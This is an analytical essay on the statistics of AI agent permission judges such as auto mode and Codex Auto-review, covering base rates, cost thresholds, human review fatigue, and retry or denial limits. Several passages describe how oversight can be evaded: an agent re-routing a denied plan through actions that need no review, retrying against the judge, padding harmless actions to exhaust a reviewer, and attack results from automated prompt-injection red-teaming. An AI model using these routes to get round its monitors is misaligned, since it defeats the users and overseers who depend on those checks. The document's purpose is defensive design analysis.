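Suppose developers calibrated a judge on a test set in which half the actions were harmful, and the judge gives a new action a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. If 1.1% of the actions the judge sees are harmful, as they are after auto mode's filter, the corrected probability is about 9%.

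The formula works if the rate of harm changes but harmful and harmless actions each keep the same mix of easy and hard cases, because the likelihood ratio of each report then stays the same. Escalation changes the mix, so the likelihood ratio can change too.

In the example with 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful actions, a judge that reviewed everything and caught 80% of the harmful actions would issue 80 correct denials and 395 false alarms, so a denied action would have a 17% chance of being harmful. Escalation multiplies the odds of harm by about 11, so the formula raises that chance to 69%. The true figure is 21%. Like multiplying the tiers' separate rates, the formula wrongly treats escalation as new evidence of harm, when the first tier escalates actions largely because of the same features that lead the judge to deny them.

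If the judge's probability is well calibrated and based on everything the first tier used, it needs no correction for escalation. Given the whole conversation, the chance that a particular force push is harmful does not depend on whether a filter flagged it, unless the filter had information the judge lacked. Both stages of auto mode read the same input, so correcting a well-calibrated probability from the reasoning stage for the higher base rate among escalated cases would make it worse.

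Usher-Smith and colleagues give a medical example of how the mix of cases can change what a positive result means, even at a fixed base rate. A doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which affects about 10% of the patients he would test. In one study, the ill people came from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and the healthy ones from an orthopedic clinic, and the test was right for 97% of each group. At a base rate of 10%, that accuracy would give a patient who tests positive a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested a general population in which 10% of people were infected. It found a recall of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a patient who tests positive only a 50% chance of infection. Both calculations use the correct base rate, but the ill and healthy people in the first study were easier to tell apart.

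### What the judge is shown

A judge's error rates also depend on the information it receives. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that look for security holes in computer systems. The client sets limits for such work, so the same scan may be permitted on one machine and forbidden on another. The researchers built tasks in which the easiest way to reach the goal broke one of these limits. Five professional security testers labeled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 recorded runs and, by majority vote, judged 7.7% of them to be violations.

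Eight AI models judged every call under five conditions. In the most limited one, the judge saw only a general policy and the proposed call. The other conditions added the user's request, then the agent's earlier calls, then summaries of what those calls returned, and finally the complete transcript with the agent's reasoning. The table gives recall and precision for five of the judges in four of the conditions.

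| Judge | Policy only, recall | Request added, recall / precision | Earlier calls added, recall / precision | Full transcript, recall / precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 79% / 40% | 87% / 50% | 86% / 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94% / 39% | 86% / 45% | 84% / 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 81% / 42% | 43% / 58% | 44% / 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 91% / 28% | 59% / 26% | 65% / 26% |
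| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | 87% / 35% | 76% / 28% | 63% / 26% |

Without the user's request, seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing, partly because most of them approved calls when they couldn't tell whether the calls were allowed. Auto mode's classifier erred toward blocking when Anthropic showed it only the tool calls. This difference may be because Anthropic's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In both tests, the judge lacked the facts it needed to separate permitted from forbidden actions, so its default determined which kind of error it made.

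More context did not always help. Adding the agent's earlier calls improved GLM-5.2's precision and recall but worsened both for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. With those calls, Sonnet 4.6 flagged far less, which raised its precision but cut its recall almost in half, to 43%. That figure does not apply to auto mode's original classifier, which also used Sonnet 4.6 with similar context but followed a step-by-step procedure with more than twenty default block rules.

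Caldwell and colleagues summarize each judge with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect judge and high only if both rates are high. GLM-5.2 with the full transcript scored highest, at 0.66. The researchers also scored each human expert against the majority of the other four. The experts averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so the best judge did slightly better than the weakest expert. The comparison is loose because the researchers scored the judges against all five experts and ran each judge only once.

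F1 also depends on the base rate, as Caldwell and colleagues warn. GLM-5.2's best result implies a false alarm rate of about 6.4%. If 1 call in 1,000 were a violation and GLM-5.2's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 1.3% and its F1 about 0.03.

The experts disagreed on 11.9% of the calls. If a first tier escalated mostly such calls, the experts would agree less often on the escalated set, and 0.78 would be too high a standard for the judge. When the judge disagreed with a label, the reason would more often be real doubt about what the user had allowed.

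The agent's own account of its work can also change the judge's verdicts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five AI judges 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant to meet several requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the screen always showed a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer. They wrote these accounts from templates, so the accounts described checks the assistant claimed to have made rather than a model's real reasoning.

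With no account, the judges missed 1.4% of the bad recommendations and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. With a detailed account, they missed none of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 60% of the good ones. The fall in misses is only about four judgments out of 285, so it could easily be chance. The rise in false alarms is much better supported, since it remained when the researchers left out any one of the 19 tasks.

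Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts lowered the judges' threshold for rejecting an answer without changing how well they could tell good answers from bad. That is plausible but hard to confirm when the judges catch nearly every error. The effect also varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of the good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases small enough to be due to chance.

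Much of the problem came from how the researchers displayed the evidence. The reviews in these tests did not name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the reasons given for false alarms mentioned the missing names. Adding the names cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, false alarms in the three most affected models rose as the accounts became more detailed. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence did not help identify false alarms, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a good answer and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

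In Advani's customer-service tests, confident messages from the agent had the opposite effect and led judges to miss failures. One difference is that Chen and colleagues always displayed the contradicting evidence next to the claim. The effect of an agent's explanations therefore seems to depend on the judge model and on what it can check. If an agent explains its unusual actions at greater length, the judge's threshold may differ between easy and hard cases. That could happen to Codex's judge, which reads the agent's visible updates, but not to auto mode's classifier, which never receives them.

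### Danger and consent

Selection helps explain why most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading consent rather than danger. The filter passes on actions that look dangerous, so nearly everything the judge receives looks dangerous, whether or not it is harmful. The judge therefore learns little from how dangerous an action looks and has to rely on the user's messages.

Those messages are often vague. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" but does not check whether the approval covers everything the action would affect. Under the classifier's already strict instructions, a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order, and a general request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting a batch of them.

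The finding may rest on very few cases, since a 17% miss rate on 52 real overeager actions means about nine misses. It still suggests where to look for improvement. A judge that was better at recognizing dangerous commands would not have caught most of the missed actions, because the judge had already recognized those commands as dangerous.

Delegation makes it harder for a classifier to tell what the user authorized. Claude Code's main agent can hand part of a task to a helper agent, which receives the main agent's instructions as if they were a user's message. A classifier that saw only the helper's session would therefore treat anything the main agent asked for as authorized. To avoid this, auto mode checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still see the user's messages. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something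 the helper read hijacked it. If the review finds a problem, the main agent gets the results with a warning attached.

### The agent's part in selection

An AI agent, unlike a tumor in medical screening, has some control over whether the judge reviews its actions. In Codex, the agent chooses when to ask to leave the sandbox, and it can often look for a way to do the task that needs no permission. In auto mode, the agent's choice between editing a project file and running a shell command can determine whether the classifier reviews the change.

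These choices can change the case mix even when they aren't deceptive. An agent that has learned which requests the judge denies may stop making them. The designers want it to give up the harmful plan, but it may instead carry out the same plan by a route that needs no review. The judge then receives fewer blatant cases and issues fewer denials, just as it would if the agent had become safer, so the denial count can't distinguish the two outcomes. When the agent avoids review this way, the harmful actions that still reach the judge are likely to be the subtle ones, so the judge's recall may fall as well.

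Retries add more hard cases. Anthropic reports that after a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually finds an alternative. The next attempt comes from the same part of the task, so it is more likely than an average action to be hard. In the worked example, suppose the agent retries each of the 274 wrongly denied actions once, in a slightly different form, and the judge denies half of the retries. The judge then has 411 false alarms on 8,574 harmless actions. Its false alarm rate rises from 3.3% to 4.8%, although neither tier has changed.

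A retry after a correct denial can change the harmful cases too. The agent has received the judge's objection, so its next proposal may avoid the feature the judge objected to and still cause the same harm. Or it may fix the problem, for example by saving a report to an approved drive instead of a public site. The judge has to tell these two kinds of proposal apart using a request that the agent wrote in response to the objection.

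Tests on recorded runs don't capture these effects. In ScopeJudge, the judges' verdicts could not affect what the agent did next, because the runs were already over. If a judge denied a forbidden scan, the scan still went ahead in the recording, and the judge's next case might be an attempt to use its results. The measured recall and precision therefore apply to an agent that no judge had stopped.

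## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

A stricter judge catches more harmful actions but also denies more harmless ones. How strict the judge should be depends on both its error rates and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the judge knows about it. Denying the action is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and that mistake costs C(false alarm). Allowing it is a mistake with probability q, and that one costs C(miss). If correct decisions cost nothing, denying is cheaper on average when

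(1 − q) × C(false alarm) < q × C(miss)

Solving for q gives the threshold:

deny if q > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should deny an action when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9.1%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the judge should deny even an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

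The table applies both ratios to the gate from the earlier examples, which catches 83% of harmful actions and denies 0.4% of harmless ones. It shows the weighted total of mistakes per million actions, with each false alarm counted as 1.

| Base rate | Precision | 1:10, no gate | 1:10, with gate | 1:1,000, no gate | 1:1,000, with gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 10,000 | 5,700 | 1,000,000 | 174,000 |
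| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 4,170 | 100,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 4,020 | 10,000 | 5,700 |

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the gate makes about 48 false alarms for each harmful action it stops, so it is worth having if a miss does more harm than 48 false alarms. At a ratio of 1:10, meaning a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the gate does more harm than it prevents. At 1:1,000, it is worth having even in the last row of the table, where 99.8% of its denials are wrong.

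Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out this kind of rule for software that detects break-ins. They argued against ranking detectors by false alarm rate alone, or by closeness to a target, because the best choice also depends on the base rate and the costs. One example is a detector with five settings. The strictest catches 60% of intrusions and flags 2 in 100,000 harmless sessions, and the loosest catches 72% and flags 15 in 100,000. They assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and took their base rate from a 1998 test with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions.

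Under these assumptions, the loosest setting has the lowest average loss, equivalent to about 0.009 false alarms per session, compared with 0.013 for the strictest setting and 0.033 for no detector. The strictest setting has the highest precision, at 66% compared with 24% for the loosest, but its loss is about 40% higher.

Average precision also doesn't show what share of the alarms added by a looser setting are real. Only 2.5% of the alarms added by moving from the second-loosest setting to the loosest are real. That is still far above the threshold of 1 ÷ 501, or 0.2%, so the extra alarms are worth having.

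The same costs can reverse the rule for combining two detectors. With two detectors like Ulvila and Gaffney's that made independent errors, responding when either one raised an alarm would have the lowest cost at this base rate, just under 0.003 per session. Responding only when both did would cost about 0.016. But responding to either alarm requires both detectors to read everything, which tiered monitoring is meant to avoid.

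### Setting a false alarm budget instead

Few organizations could say how many mistaken denials would be as bad as one deleted database. The usual alternative is to set the highest tolerable false alarm rate and catch as much harm as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved that flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios first catches the most harm for a given false alarm rate. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and a reviewer has time for 20 false alarms, the limit is 0.2%.

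This approach is practical because it doesn't require estimates of costs or the base rate, but every budget implies a judgment about costs. A budget of 2 false alarms per 100,000 sessions would force Ulvila and Gaffney's detector to its strictest setting. At the base rate in their example, that setting has the lowest expected cost only if a missed intrusion costs less than about eight times as much as a false alarm. A company that believes a miss costs 500 times as much would contradict itself by adopting this budget, and it probably wouldn't notice.

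A fixed budget also doesn't adjust when the agent changes. If a new model does harm ten times as often, the judge should flag more cases under the cost rule, but the budget leaves the threshold where it was. A budget makes most sense when there is a hard limit, such as the number of cases a person can read in a day. An extra false alarm does little harm below that limit, but above it the reviewer starts to neglect other cases.

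### Denying an agent or interrupting a person

Axelsson expected a security officer to stop caring about alarms that were wrong 98% of the time. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, auto mode's denials may be wrong about as often. The main reply to Axelsson's argument is that nobody has to read most of these denials. Anthropic writes that a false alarm in auto mode leads only to a single retry by the agent.

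At 48 false alarms per catch, denials that each take the agent a few seconds to work around add up to a few minutes for each harmful action stopped. If every denial instead took five minutes of a developer's time, the total would be four hours per catch. Suppose a miss is as bad as 10,000 retries and an interruption is as bad as 50. Denying an action is then worthwhile above a 0.01% chance of harm if the agent only has to retry once, and above 0.5% if the denial interrupts someone.

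Real systems mix the two. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, the agent continued by itself after four of seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If an interruption costs as much as 50 retries, the average denial costs 22, and nearly all of that comes from the interruptions. Cutting the interruptions from three in seven to one in seven would bring the average down to 8 without making the judge any more accurate. (The proportions could be different for false alarms alone.)

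I﻿n this respect the base-rate argument loses much of its force against agent gates, but only as long as denials stay cheap.

### How cheap denials become expensive

Some tasks can't be done without the blocked action. If the user asked for a force push and the judge blocks it, the agent can only stop or do something else, and an unattended run might lose a night's work. Auto mode also has hard denials for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organization. According to Anthropic, a user who still wants such an action has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. A false alarm on one of these actions therefore causes more disruption than a retry, and leaving auto mode to get around it removes the protection.

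Friction of this kind has led people to leave safer modes before. Trębacz and colleagues list a security risk of manual approval: frustrated users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files contributed to 31, some of which were also among the 80. We can't tell from these counts how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many users had it on without incident.

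A stricter judge can stop fewer harmful actions overall if its false alarms lead users to switch it off. Suppose a judge catches 83% of harmful actions when it is on, but users disable it in a quarter of sessions out of annoyance. If harm is equally common in all sessions, it stops 62% of harmful actions overall. A more lenient judge that catches 75% and stays on in 95% of sessions stops 71%. The cost rule doesn't account for this unless the weight given to a false alarm includes its effect on whether users keep the judge on.

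Exemptions are a slower version of the same problem, and computer security has a long record of them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which it raises no alarm. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection that covered a type of attack. Among exclusions that named a file path, 64.1% would also exempt an attacker who chose the right file name.

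Each exclusion probably made sense when someone wrote it. It takes only a minute to add one and silence an annoying alarm, but anyone who wants to remove it has to find out why it was there. The same is true of a rule that lets an agent run every Python command. Experts maintain SigmaHQ in public, so individual users' settings files may well be less tidy, although Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not study such files.

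### How well people review prompts

If a judge's false alarms are tolerable because no person reads them, it matters how much protection human review would have provided. Users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts at the time Anthropic described auto mode's design, and 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

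A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers aren't paying attention. If 1 prompt in 1,000 concerned a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. OpenAI's judge approves about 99% of what it reviews, and that rate alone doesn't show that it reviews carelessly. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach. Testing whether reviewers catch harmful actions requires showing them harmful actions.

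Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The individual cells below can be calculated from the totals and overlaps it published.

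| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

If these testers had reviewed everything auto mode let through, they would have caught only 6 of its 116 misses. If they had instead made the final decision on its denials, with the same level of attention as in the study, the combined recall would have been 13%. A person who sees that a judge has blocked something would probably look harder at it, but the study didn't test that.

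There are good reasons to doubt that the real gap is this wide. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. Those who approved a destructive command may have been careless, or they may have reasonably guessed that nothing there mattered. The published results also leave out false alarms, the harmless commands that either side blocked. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The company also had an obvious interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Still, the measured gap is 75 percentage points, so these problems could shrink it a lot without eliminating it.

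Other researchers have found that people do much better. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers blocked 45% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 76% with a display that restated the user's instructions and linked the request to the earlier steps that led to it.

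With the linked display, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and wrongful denials rose from 8% to 14% of safe requests. The likelihood ratio of a denial was about 5 with either display, so the extra information made people more suspicious without making their denials more reliable. Their approvals did become more reliable, because fewer unsafe requests got through. Most of that gain came from showing more facts. People who saw the same facts in a plain log in time order blocked 68% of unsafe requests, and the difference between that and the linked display could be chance.

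Yan (2026) compared human and automated review in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who approved each action themselves blocked roughly 60% of those 7, and automated review blocked roughly 54%. A third group wrote their own standing rules and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

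These three studies differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but harmful requests made up 39% to 50% of the cases in the two where people did well, while each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one harmful request. Even close attention may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to make the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not a task's defects were easy to find.

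### When more review makes things worse

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, which he labeled by hand and deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. A language model scored each action's risk, and a guard escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The probability that the reviewer makes the right decision after ℓ reviews is

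r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is always right for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 70% at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that run at that rate | Dangerous actions that run if everything escalates |
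|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. But without fatigue, Turan had found that escalating almost everything gave the lowest total loss when he counted a missed catastrophe as 50 false alarms.

As Turan says, the peak below full escalation is a consequence of his formula. He assumed that reviewers tire and chose how fast, without fitting either to data from people. If reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, escalating another dangerous action could only help. The figure of 64% to 72% also isn't a guide for real agents, because 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous by Turan's labels, so even a perfect guard would have escalated about two-thirds of them. The simulation does show that designers can't treat the reviewer's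 error rate as fixed when they change the number of cases.

It also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who put 50 harmless actions before a malicious one got it past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

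### Measured alert fatigue

Security teams have complained of alert fatigue for decades, and they do receive a large volume of alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analyzed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center's nine-member security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, or at least 2,600 per person. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. An alert on a force push that an AI agent was asked to make would also be a benign trigger.

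A team of nine can't read that many alerts, and from 2020 the center blocked some of the traffic automatically. These figures measure the analysts' workload but not how it affects their judgment. On that question, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, relies on analysts' own perceptions and on reports from practitioners.

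*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* measured how false alarms affect judgment. Each of 51 volunteers, recruited at a university, sorted 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer and had a median precision of 33%, compared with 80% for the other group. The paper concludes that false alarms make analysts less precise.

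Bayes' theorem accounts for most of that drop. The first group caught a median of 83% of real attacks, which together with 80% precision implies that it wrongly escalated about 21% of false alarms. With the same error rates, the second group would have had a precision of about 39%, because only 7 of its 50 alarms were real. The share of attacks caught did not differ between the groups by more than chance could explain, and both groups got the same share of all their decisions right. So the experiment supports the claim that false alarms waste time, but gives little sign that they damage judgment, at least within an hour.

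There is stronger evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Airport screeners and radiologists show the same effect.

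Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The largest shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

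A higher threshold for rare targets can be rational, because under the cost rule the likelihood ratio needed to justify an alarm rises as harm becomes rarer. The danger is that people raise their threshold because they rarely see a target, regardless of the harm a miss would cause. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, since nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A developer who approves hundreds of prompts without incident gets similar feedback. Distraction may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed misses mainly to distraction in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

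Airports plant fake weapons in X-ray images to train and monitor their screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T afterward, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

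A coding tool could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the same way, though each one would add an interruption. The benefit might also be limited to the kinds of command it plants, because in a later experiment with two kinds of target, planted targets mainly helped people find real ones of the same kind. Practice at spotting a command that wipes a disk may not help a reviewer notice an ordinary force push that the user never requested.

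## Repeated attempts and deliberate probing of the boundary

Because an agent can try again after a denial, a harmful plan may come before the judge several times, and it needs only one approval. If the judge misses a share m of harmful actions and its verdicts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − m)^k. Therefore:

chance that at least one attempt passes = 1 − (1 − m)^k

Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, so the probability that at least one of three independent attempts would get past it is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. At a miss rate of 7%, the probability is 20%.

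Independence is one extreme. At the other, the judge always gives the same answer to the same action, so the chance of a miss stays at 17% however often the agent repeats it. Real attempts lie between the two. In the last column below, one plan in ten has an 80% chance of being missed on each attempt and the other nine have a 10% chance, which also averages 17%.

| Attempts | 17% missed, independent | 7% missed, independent | 17% missed on average, uneven |
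|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% | 34% |
| 10 | 84% | 52% | 69% |

If each new attempt is no better than the last, miss rates that vary between plans always lower the chance that repeated attempts succeed, because a plan the judge has already caught twice is probably one it is good at catching. An agent that uses the judge's objections to improve its proposal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

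Tests of prompt injection show the same pattern. They measure how often hidden instructions take over the agent rather than a judge's miss rate, but the arithmetic is the same. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacks for all the results below. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic published the others with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

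| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

Successful attacks tend to cluster in a few weak spots. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, 5 of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Five successes scattered at random would have fallen in about four different scenarios.

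Repetition can also help the defender. If an attack must pass review at each of three steps, a judge with a 17% miss rate and independent errors would let the whole attack through only 0.5% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues measured a recall of 96.1% for Auto-review on a set of hard test cases, counting an attack as caught if the judge would have denied any of its actions. But the judge's errors on related steps are unlikely to be independent. If it wrongly treats the work as authorized by the user at the first step, it will probably do the same at the next two.

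Attempts can also be spread across sessions. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes it. If the attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each agent, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works on at least one of a thousand agents is 63%. Limiting denials within each session does not reduce this risk.

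### Stopping after repeated denials

Anthropic describes auto mode's limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session as a backstop against an agent "repeatedly pushing towards an outcome the user wouldn't want". Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's version of this limit makes the agent less likely to game the judge.

The rule helps by limiting k. Auto mode stops an agent that proposes only harmful actions after at most three failures, so the agent's chance of success is 43% if attempts are independent, compared with 84% if it could try ten times. The limit is weaker in unattended runs, which now continue after reaching it.

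The other benefit is that a run of denials is evidence about the session. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory of such evidence in the 1940s. In his sequential test, an inspector updates the odds after every observation and stops as soon as they are high enough or low enough to decide:

odds that the session is harmful = odds at the start × likelihood ratio of each verdict so far

Suppose that in 1 session in 10,000, every action the agent sends for review is harmful. For the gate with a likelihood ratio of 208, two independent denials would raise the chance of harm to 81%, as before, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. Each approval would multiply the odds of harm by 0.17. In theory, repeated denials can identify a harmful session with near certainty, even though nearly all of the gate's single alarms are false.

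Clustered false alarms undo most of this. Suppose again that in ordinary sessions the judge denies half of the retries that follow a wrongful denial. The second and third denials each multiply the odds of a harmful session by only 0.83 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.7, and the chance that the session is harmful after three denials is about 5% instead of 99.9%. Even if the judge denied every retry in harmful sessions, the chance would be about 8%.

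Clustering also makes the rule interrupt far more ordinary work. If errors were independent, about 6 in a million sessions with 100 harmless reviewed actions would have three denials in a row. If half of the actions that follow a denial are also denied, about 9 in 100 such sessions would.

Even when there is only a 5% chance that something is wrong, stopping is worthwhile under the cost rule if letting a harmful session continue is more than about 18 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one. But a developer who sees that auto mode has stopped should not conclude that the agent was probably misbehaving. A technical fault can also produce a run of denials because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code denies an action when the server returns no verdict on it. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

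Both products use simpler rules than Wald's. OpenAI says that in Codex, any verdict other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials to zero. In Wald's test, one approval after two denials would leave the odds at more than 7,000 times their starting value. The products' longer limits recover some of this lost evidence. Auto mode's limit of twenty applies to the whole session, so at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 5,000 harmless reviewed actions would be expected to reach it through false alarms alone. Codex instead counts denials among the last 50 reviews in the current turn. At the same rate, 50 harmless reviews would average 0.2 false alarms, so reaching the limit of ten is much stronger evidence of trouble, however long the agent has been working.

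### Why the average miss rate misleads

An average miss rate applies to a fixed mix of harmful actions, which is roughly what accidents produce, but an adversary can choose the mix. Suppose a judge misses 1% of most kinds of harmful action but 50% of one unusual kind that makes up 5% of accidents. Its average miss rate is about 3.5%, but its miss rate is 50% against an attacker who has found the unusual kind and uses nothing else. Improving the judge on the other kinds would lower the average without affecting that attacker. For the same reason, the people who attacked Anthropic's chatbot classifiers looked for one method that would work on many questions.

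Tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, show how much an attack's success can depend on the effort behind it. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 27 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in every scenario. Adding probes that scan incoming text for hijacking attempts cut the success rates to 0.39% for the original attacker and 18.21% for the stronger one.

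Both tests targeted Opus 5, and they show that a low rate against one attacker gives little assurance about a better one. Neither figure is a forecast for ordinary use. The attacker trained on the scenarios that Gray Swan then used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The tests also left out auto mode's action classifier.

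### Inspection games

The adversary may also decide whether to attack, in which case the base rate of attacks depends on the defense. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They first studied it for arms control, where an inspector can't check every site and the other side, knowing this, decides whether to cheat.

Let d be the chance of catching a harmful action, which is the share of actions reviewed multiplied by the judge's recall. The adversary gains g if the action gets through and loses L if the judge catches it. Cheating doesn't pay when

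d > g ÷ (g + L)

If being caught is nine times as bad for an agent as succeeding is good, a 10% chance of detection reduces the expected gain from an attempt to zero. A judge with 83% recall could provide that chance by reviewing a random 12% of actions.

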